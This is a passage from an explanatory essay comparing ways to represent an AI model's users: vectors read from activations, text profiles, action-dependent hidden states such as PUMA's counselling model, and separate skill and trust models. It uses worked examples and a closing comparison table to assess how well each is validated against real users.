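An affinity vector can't distinguish Priya, who checked the assistant's advice about her loan, from Leo, who took it on trust. A designer could instead represent the user with a vector taken from the language model's internal activity, a description in ordinary language, a hidden state that changes with each action the assistant takes, or a separate small model for each skill and attitude. Researchers have built all of these but have seldom checked them against independent facts about real users.

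### Vectors read from a language model's activations

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. If the model has inferred that a user is a beginner, the activations should contain some trace of this. Researchers look for such traces with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the activations.

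*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compresses what a model has inferred about a user into 128 numbers. The method starts from 13 attributes, each with two to six possible values, including education, income, emotional state, trust in AI and tolerance of its errors. After the model reads a conversation, the researchers ask it multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives each answer. They rotate the options, since their order can affect the model's choice, and vary the wording. They then average the results and call these averages the model's beliefs about the user.

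They then run two copies of the model. One copy reads the conversation, and a matrix A reduces 4,096 of its activations to a vector of 128 numbers. The other copy sees only a multiple-choice question. A second matrix, B, expands the 128 numbers back to 4,096, and the researchers add these to the second copy's activations. Training adjusts A and B, and nothing else, until the second copy answers as the model did after reading the conversation. For each question, the mismatch is

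the sum over possible answers of b × log(b / b̂),

where b is the probability from the model that read the conversation and b̂ the probability from the copy that didn't. If b is 0.8 for "trusting" and 0.2 for "skeptical", and b̂ is 0.5 for both, the mismatch is 0.19. It falls to zero when the probabilities agree. Since the second copy never sees the conversation, everything it "knows" about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

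Holmov and colleagues trained and tested this on about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. To see how much the compression lost, they trained probes to predict the model's top answer for each attribute from either the full activations or the 128 numbers. To see whether the vector could change the model's answers, they added differences between average vectors to the activations. For example, they subtracted the average vector for users the model classified as skeptical from the average for those it classified as trusting.

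| Model | Probe score, full activations | Probe score, 128 numbers | Answers flipped using full activations | Answers flipped using 128 numbers | Answers flipped by a random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 21% | 78% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 38% | 51% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 21% | 44% | 15% |

The probe score runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common values of an attribute equally. Random vectors scored about 0.32, so the 128 numbers kept nearly all of what a simple probe could read. The 128 numbers also worked much better for changing the model's answers, at least in Llama.

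But the attributes are not independent. When the researchers targeted one attribute in Llama, 37 per cent of the answers about the other 12 attributes changed too. The directions for trust in AI, tolerance of errors, interaction style and the user's intentions were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical directions). A vector like this may represent a friendly but skeptical user poorly.

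The researchers chose the vector's size, so the figure of 128 is also weak evidence of how many dimensions a user needs. The 13 attributes have 44 possible values in total, and since the probabilities for each attribute sum to one, 31 numbers would be enough to record all the answers. The questions determined what the vector had to contain, and none of them is about whether the user checked a piece of advice. Even if Priya had typed her sums into the chat, training would not have particularly favored keeping them in the vector.

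The vector has no update rule either. The method recomputes it at each turn from activations that depend on the whole transcript, so nobody has shown that the previous vector and the new message are enough to produce the next one. Holmov and colleagues leave tracking users over long interactions to future work.

### What a model believes about a user and what is true

The probes in these experiments succeed when they match the model's answers. Llama's answers put 94 per cent of users in the university-educated group, and a probe that reproduces this counts as accurate even if many of those users never went to university. Holmov and colleagues say explicitly that they are trying to capture who the model takes the user to be. For each pair of models, they also found at least 25,000 conversations on which the models' beliefs differed, and in most of these cases at most one model can be right.

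A company that tracked this vector could therefore learn that its model had started treating users as more trusting. It would have to ask users, or watch whether they checked the assistant's answers, to find out whether they had become more trusting.

In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues built a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot had inferred about them and let them change it. Their probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. The users were role-played, and this earlier work used a different ground truth, the attribute assigned to each role.

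Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of that accuracy the wording of the conversations could explain by training a classifier on short runs of letters and words, without access to the model's activations. It scored 92 to 98 per cent, and all the dashboard's published reading probes fell within its margin of error. A conversation written to reveal that someone is a retired teacher contains words that give this away, and a classifier can detect them from the text alone.

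Garg calls the score available from such surface features the floor, and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. A probe's performance is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.95, a ceiling of 1 and a probe at 0.97, the result is 0.4. If the true floor were 0.02 higher, the result would be zero. The dashboard's scores are in this range, so, as Garg concludes, they don't show whether the model represents its users. A test in which surface wording doesn't help the text classifier would give better evidence. Garg found one for probes that detect whether a statement is true. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, the text classifier scored 49 per cent, about chance, while the published probes reached 97 per cent.

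Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random vectors but not with a text-only classifier, so the probes' results may partly reflect wording. The flipped answers are separate evidence because the researchers produced them by changing the activations and not the text. They show that the vector can influence the model's answers about a user, but not that those answers are accurate.

Another of their experiments suggests that how well a probe works depends on how researchers obtain its training examples. They trained probes on messages that opened with a statement such as "I don't really trust AI answers". These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34. Most people don't state their attitude to AI before asking a question, so probes trained this way may be nearly useless for most users.

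### Describing the user in words

A text profile replaces the vector with a description in ordinary language. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) give a language model some of a person's ratings and ask it to describe the values behind them. A profile might describe someone who defends free expression but objects to insults aimed at individuals. The researchers fine-tune a second language model to predict the person's answer to a new question from the profile.

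They measure a profile's usable information, which is how much it reduces the second model's prediction error compared with knowing nothing about the person. The error for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that without any information the model gives a person's actual answer a probability of 0.5, which is an error of 1 bit. With a profile, the probability rises to 0.6 and the error falls to 0.74 bits, so the profile contains 0.26 bits of usable information. If the full set of ratings raises the probability to 0.64, it contains 0.36 bits, and the profile has kept about 74 per cent of the ratings' usable information.

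On four large datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 per cent of the usable information in the ratings. They also held more information than a full set of demographic facts, except on political opinions, where party allegiance was highly informative. The percentage is a share of the improvement that the ratings made possible, so a profile can keep 74 per cent of it and still leave the model giving the right answer a probability of only 0.6, as in the example above.

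Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that each shared one profile. For political opinions and toxicity, two groups preserved 51 and 60 per cent of the usable information, and eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. Three bits are enough to identify one of eight groups, so the differences that a profile could capture on these tasks were very simple, although the toxicity data came from only 160 people. For hate speech and moral judgments, eight groups captured much less. PRISM is the dataset closest to an assistant's work, because people chose between chat replies, but it was too small for a firm conclusion.

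A text profile has some clear advantages over a vector. It can include conditions, such as that Ana wants short answers about code and long ones about her health. It can record that Priya did her own sums, if whoever writes the profile knows this and thinks it worth including. A user can also read and correct it.

The drawback of a text profile is that reading predictions from it is complicated. Inserting "not" can reverse the profile's meaning, and the prediction comes from a language model with billions of parameters and built-in assumptions about what people with certain values are like. Even a short profile therefore isn't low-dimensional in the sense used for vectors.

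A model may also fail to act on the information in a user's profile. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) repeated a 2024 study by Ramos and colleagues in which one language model summarised each person's past reviews and another predicted their ratings from the summary. The repeat found similar accuracy. On Amazon's film and television ratings, the typical error was 0.95 stars, compared with 0.93 for matrix factorisation.

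They then edited the profile of someone who loved romantic comedies to say that their favourite genre was crime and mystery thrillers. Predicted ratings rose by 0.09 stars for crime titles, but they also rose by 0.06 for romance and 0.07 for action, and the differences between genres were small enough to be chance. The ranking of 330 titles hardly changed. Much like the allowance for Joe, who marks every film 0.3 stars below average, the profile captured how generously the person rated films but little about what they liked.

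Mamie and van den Bergh got the same result when they changed the activations directly. They pushed the activations from romance towards crime until a probe's estimate of the probability that the user preferred crime rose from 6 to 100 per cent, but the predicted ratings of crime titles fell very slightly. A probe's estimate of the user's preferences can therefore change completely while the recommendations barely change. The flip rates for the 128-number vector were measured on multiple-choice questions about the user, so they may not apply to recommendations.

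In another test, each method ranked a title that a person had chosen against 99 others. The profile model placed the chosen title at the 54th percentile when it saw only titles and at the 51st when it also saw descriptions, where chance is the 50th. Ranking by popularity placed it at the 70th. But ordinary matrix factorisation trained to predict ratings reached only the 55th, while a version trained to rank items reached the 81st. Mamie and van den Bergh therefore attribute the profile model's weak result more to the training objective than to the use of text. A profile might do much better in a system trained to rank.

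A profile written in words also doesn't resolve uncertainty about why a person made a choice. If someone has just switched from treatment A to treatment B, "dislikes side effects" and "doubts that treatment A works" explain the switch equally well, and a language model given only the choice has to guess which one to write.

### States that respond to what the assistant does

None of these methods predicts how a user will change. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, describe a system called PUMA that is meant to. At each turn the user has a hidden state s, the assistant takes an action a, and the user says something, o. The model has two parts:

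p(new s, o | old s, a) = p(new s | old s, a) × p(o | new s).

The first factor describes how each action is likely to change the state, and the second describes what people in each state tend to say. This generalizes the taste models described earlier by replacing their fixed update with probabilities.

Luo and colleagues apply it to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons for changing a habit. The state has three values. In precontemplation the client doesn't see a problem, in contemplation they see it but are undecided, and in preparation they are planning what to do. Suppose we are certain a smoker is in contemplation, and the counsellor's next remark has a 30 per cent chance of moving them to preparation and otherwise leaves them where they are. The smoker replies, "I could maybe cut down at weekends." Suppose 10 per cent of people in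 contemplation and 40 per cent of those in preparation would say something like this. Multiplying the probability of each stage by the probability of such a reply gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for contemplation and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for preparation, so the probability that the smoker is in preparation is now 0.12 / 0.19, or 63 per cent.

PUMA's theory derives this kind of update from the free energy principle, an idea from neuroscience on which an agent keeps its beliefs in line with its observations by reducing surprise. The same principle gives each possible action a score, with lower scores being better:

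expected uncertainty about the next state + expected value of −log(how much the designer prefers the client's response).

An open-ended question may score well on the first term because the answer reveals a lot, and practical information may score well on the second because it helps the client progress. The designer has to supply the preferences, here for progress towards preparation, and the theory doesn't determine whether that progress is good for the client.

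The working system only loosely implements the equations. Prompted language models update the state, and the transition model is a list of written rules, each linking a state, an action and the state that follows. Under the published prompt for choosing an action, a language model considers what it still needs to learn and what would help the client progress, then names one of 17 types of counselling move. One type, "give information", covers both true and false information, so the state can't change differently depending on which is given.

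On 427 turns from real counselling transcripts, PUMA identified the client's current stage correctly 68.9 per cent of the time. A language model given one long prompt did so 66.7 per cent of the time, a difference of about nine turns. PUMA predicted the next stage correctly 71.7 per cent of the time. Clients probably stay in the same stage for several turns, so a rule that always predicts no change would be a useful comparison, but it wasn't tested.

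PUMA had a clearer lead on AnnoMI, a set of 133 counselling transcripts in which experts labelled each client statement as favouring change, resisting it or neutral. It got 64 per cent of current labels and 53 per cent of next labels right, compared with 60 and 43 per cent for the better of two long-prompt baselines. However, these labels describe what the client said, and a client can talk about change without being ready for it.

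It is less clear where the stage labels come from. Luo and colleagues took them from a benchmark in *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025), which has 38 hand-annotated client profiles from AnnoMI. The turn-by-turn labels may well come from a companion paper by much the same team, *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, GPT-4 labelled the clients' stages, and two people who reviewed its labels together agreed with 87 per cent of them. If PUMA's labels were made this way, its accuracy measures how well one language model agrees with another. Even expert labels would be interpretations of a transcript, since nobody asked the clients how ready they were to change.

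The simulator sets a simulated client's true stage, but that stage may be too easy to infer. The counsellor in the CAMI paper inferred it correctly 93 per cent of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues got 50 per cent on the real transcripts, using the same method with a smaller language model. The smaller model may account for some of the drop, but simulated clients also say what a language model predicts someone at their stage would say, and real clients might not.

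Luo and colleagues used simulated clients for their main test of whether PUMA can change people. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, 76 per cent of the clients reached preparation within 20 turns, compared with 52 per cent for the best competing method. PUMA's figure fell to 62 per cent when the researchers withheld the transition rules from the part that chooses actions. PUMA's two percentages match 22 and 18 clients out of 29, so the rules made a difference of about four clients.

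The three stages are not a sufficient state even for the simulated clients in PUMA's own test. Each client has a list of motivations, beliefs and acceptable plans, and a readiness number that goes up when the counsellor mentions something on the list. Two clients in contemplation can have different lists and readiness levels, and will then react differently to the same remark. PUMA partly makes up for this by storing facts about the client in a separate text memory. Luo and colleagues use the simulator only to compare methods and don't claim that the results would hold for patients.

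### Separate models for skills and trust

Another approach is to give each component of the user its own small model. For skills, the best-known is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for tutoring software. It treats each skill as something a learner either has or lacks, and tracks the probability that they have it. After each exercise, the software revises this probability in light of the answer, giving k, and then allows for learning:

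new probability = k + (1 − k) × T,

where T is the chance that someone who lacks the skill picks it up from the exercise.

For example, a programmer might have a 0.4 probability of knowing how to debug a loop. People with the skill get an exercise wrong 10 per cent of the time, and people without it guess right 20 per cent of the time. If the programmer gets an exercise right, k is 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75. With T at 0.1, the new probability that they have the skill is 0.775. If they get the exercise wrong, the new probability is 0.17.

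The basic model assumes that people never forget, so it can't represent a programmer whose ability declines during a year of delegating work. A designer could add a chance F of losing the skill, which changes the formula to k(1 − F) + (1 − k)T. The designer could also let T and F depend on what the assistant does. T might be near zero when the assistant supplies the answer and higher when it gives a hint, which would fit the difference between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints in the fractions experiment.

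Knowledge tracing also needs evidence of unaided work. If the assistant writes the code, the code is equally likely to be correct whether or not the programmer has the skill, so k stays at 0.4 no matter how many programs they finish together. As with the hidden skill, the solution is to occasionally test the programmer without the assistant.

Even with tests, the estimates can be ambiguous. Suppose one analyst assumes that 40 per cent of learners start with the skill and that those without it guess right 20 per cent of the time, while another assumes 30 per cent for both. Both predict that 48 per cent of first answers will be correct. They also predict the same average at every later exercise, because the share of learners without the skill shrinks at the same rate. Each learner's sequence of right and wrong answers can in principle show which assumptions fit better. If no learner's skill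 changes between two exercises, the first analyst expects 35 per cent of learners to get both right and the second expects 31 per cent.

Researchers who study how people rely on machines have long modelled trust in a similar way, as a quantity that rises and falls with the machine's performance. A simple version is

new trust = old trust + r × (outcome − old trust),

where the outcome is 1 if the assistant turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. When the mistake about the coat lowered Priya's and Leo's trust from 0.9 to 0.55, r was 0.39. If r were the same for successes, three correct answers would bring their trust back to about 0.90. If people regained trust more slowly than they lost it, with r at 0.05 for successes, it would take about 30.

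The outcome in this formula has to be what the user notices. People in the persuasion experiments showed little sign of noticing inaccurate claims, so using the assistant's real error rate would predict losses of trust that never happen. Behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of trust. A programmer who accepts code without editing it may trust the assistant, or may have read every line and found nothing wrong.

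Separate models make it easy to see what each number is supposed to measure, and the numbers for skills and trust can be checked without relying on a language model's opinion. These models are weakest at representing the links between components. Even a perfect model of trust would not distinguish Priya from Leo, because it doesn't record what their beliefs are based on. A designer also can't assume that people who trust an adviser more are easier to sway, since that link did not hold in the experiment on imagined conflicts.

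### Scores on the three standards

The table scores each representation on predicting the user's next response, predicting how the user will change under other messages, judging whether a change was good, and identifiability. The first row includes low-rank reward models, which are preference vectors for replies. "Untested" means the studies described here don't test the representation on that criterion.

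| Representation | Next response | Change under other messages | Whether a change was good | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | Good for films; little or no gain from individual vectors for replies | Only if the assumed update rule is right | No | Affinities yes; coordinates only after fixing some items or labels |
| Vector read from activations | Untested; it predicts the model's answers about the user | Untested; it has no update rule | No | The model's beliefs largely yes; the user's real attributes unchecked |
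| Text profile | Good for opinions and ratings; poor at picking out chosen items when trained on ratings | Untested | No, though it can state what the user values | Partly; the words have meanings, but different profiles can fit the same choices |
| State with action-dependent transitions (PUMA) | Partly; it predicts a label, not the reply itself | Partly; tested mainly on simulated clients | Only by the designer's stated preference | Partly; it depends on labels taken from transcripts |
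| Separate models for skills and trust | Good for exercises; weak for open conversation | Partly, if the rates depend on the message; links between components are missing | Partly; they can show a lost skill or misplaced trust, but not how much it matters | Skills yes, with unaided tests; trust only with direct questions or checks on behaviour |
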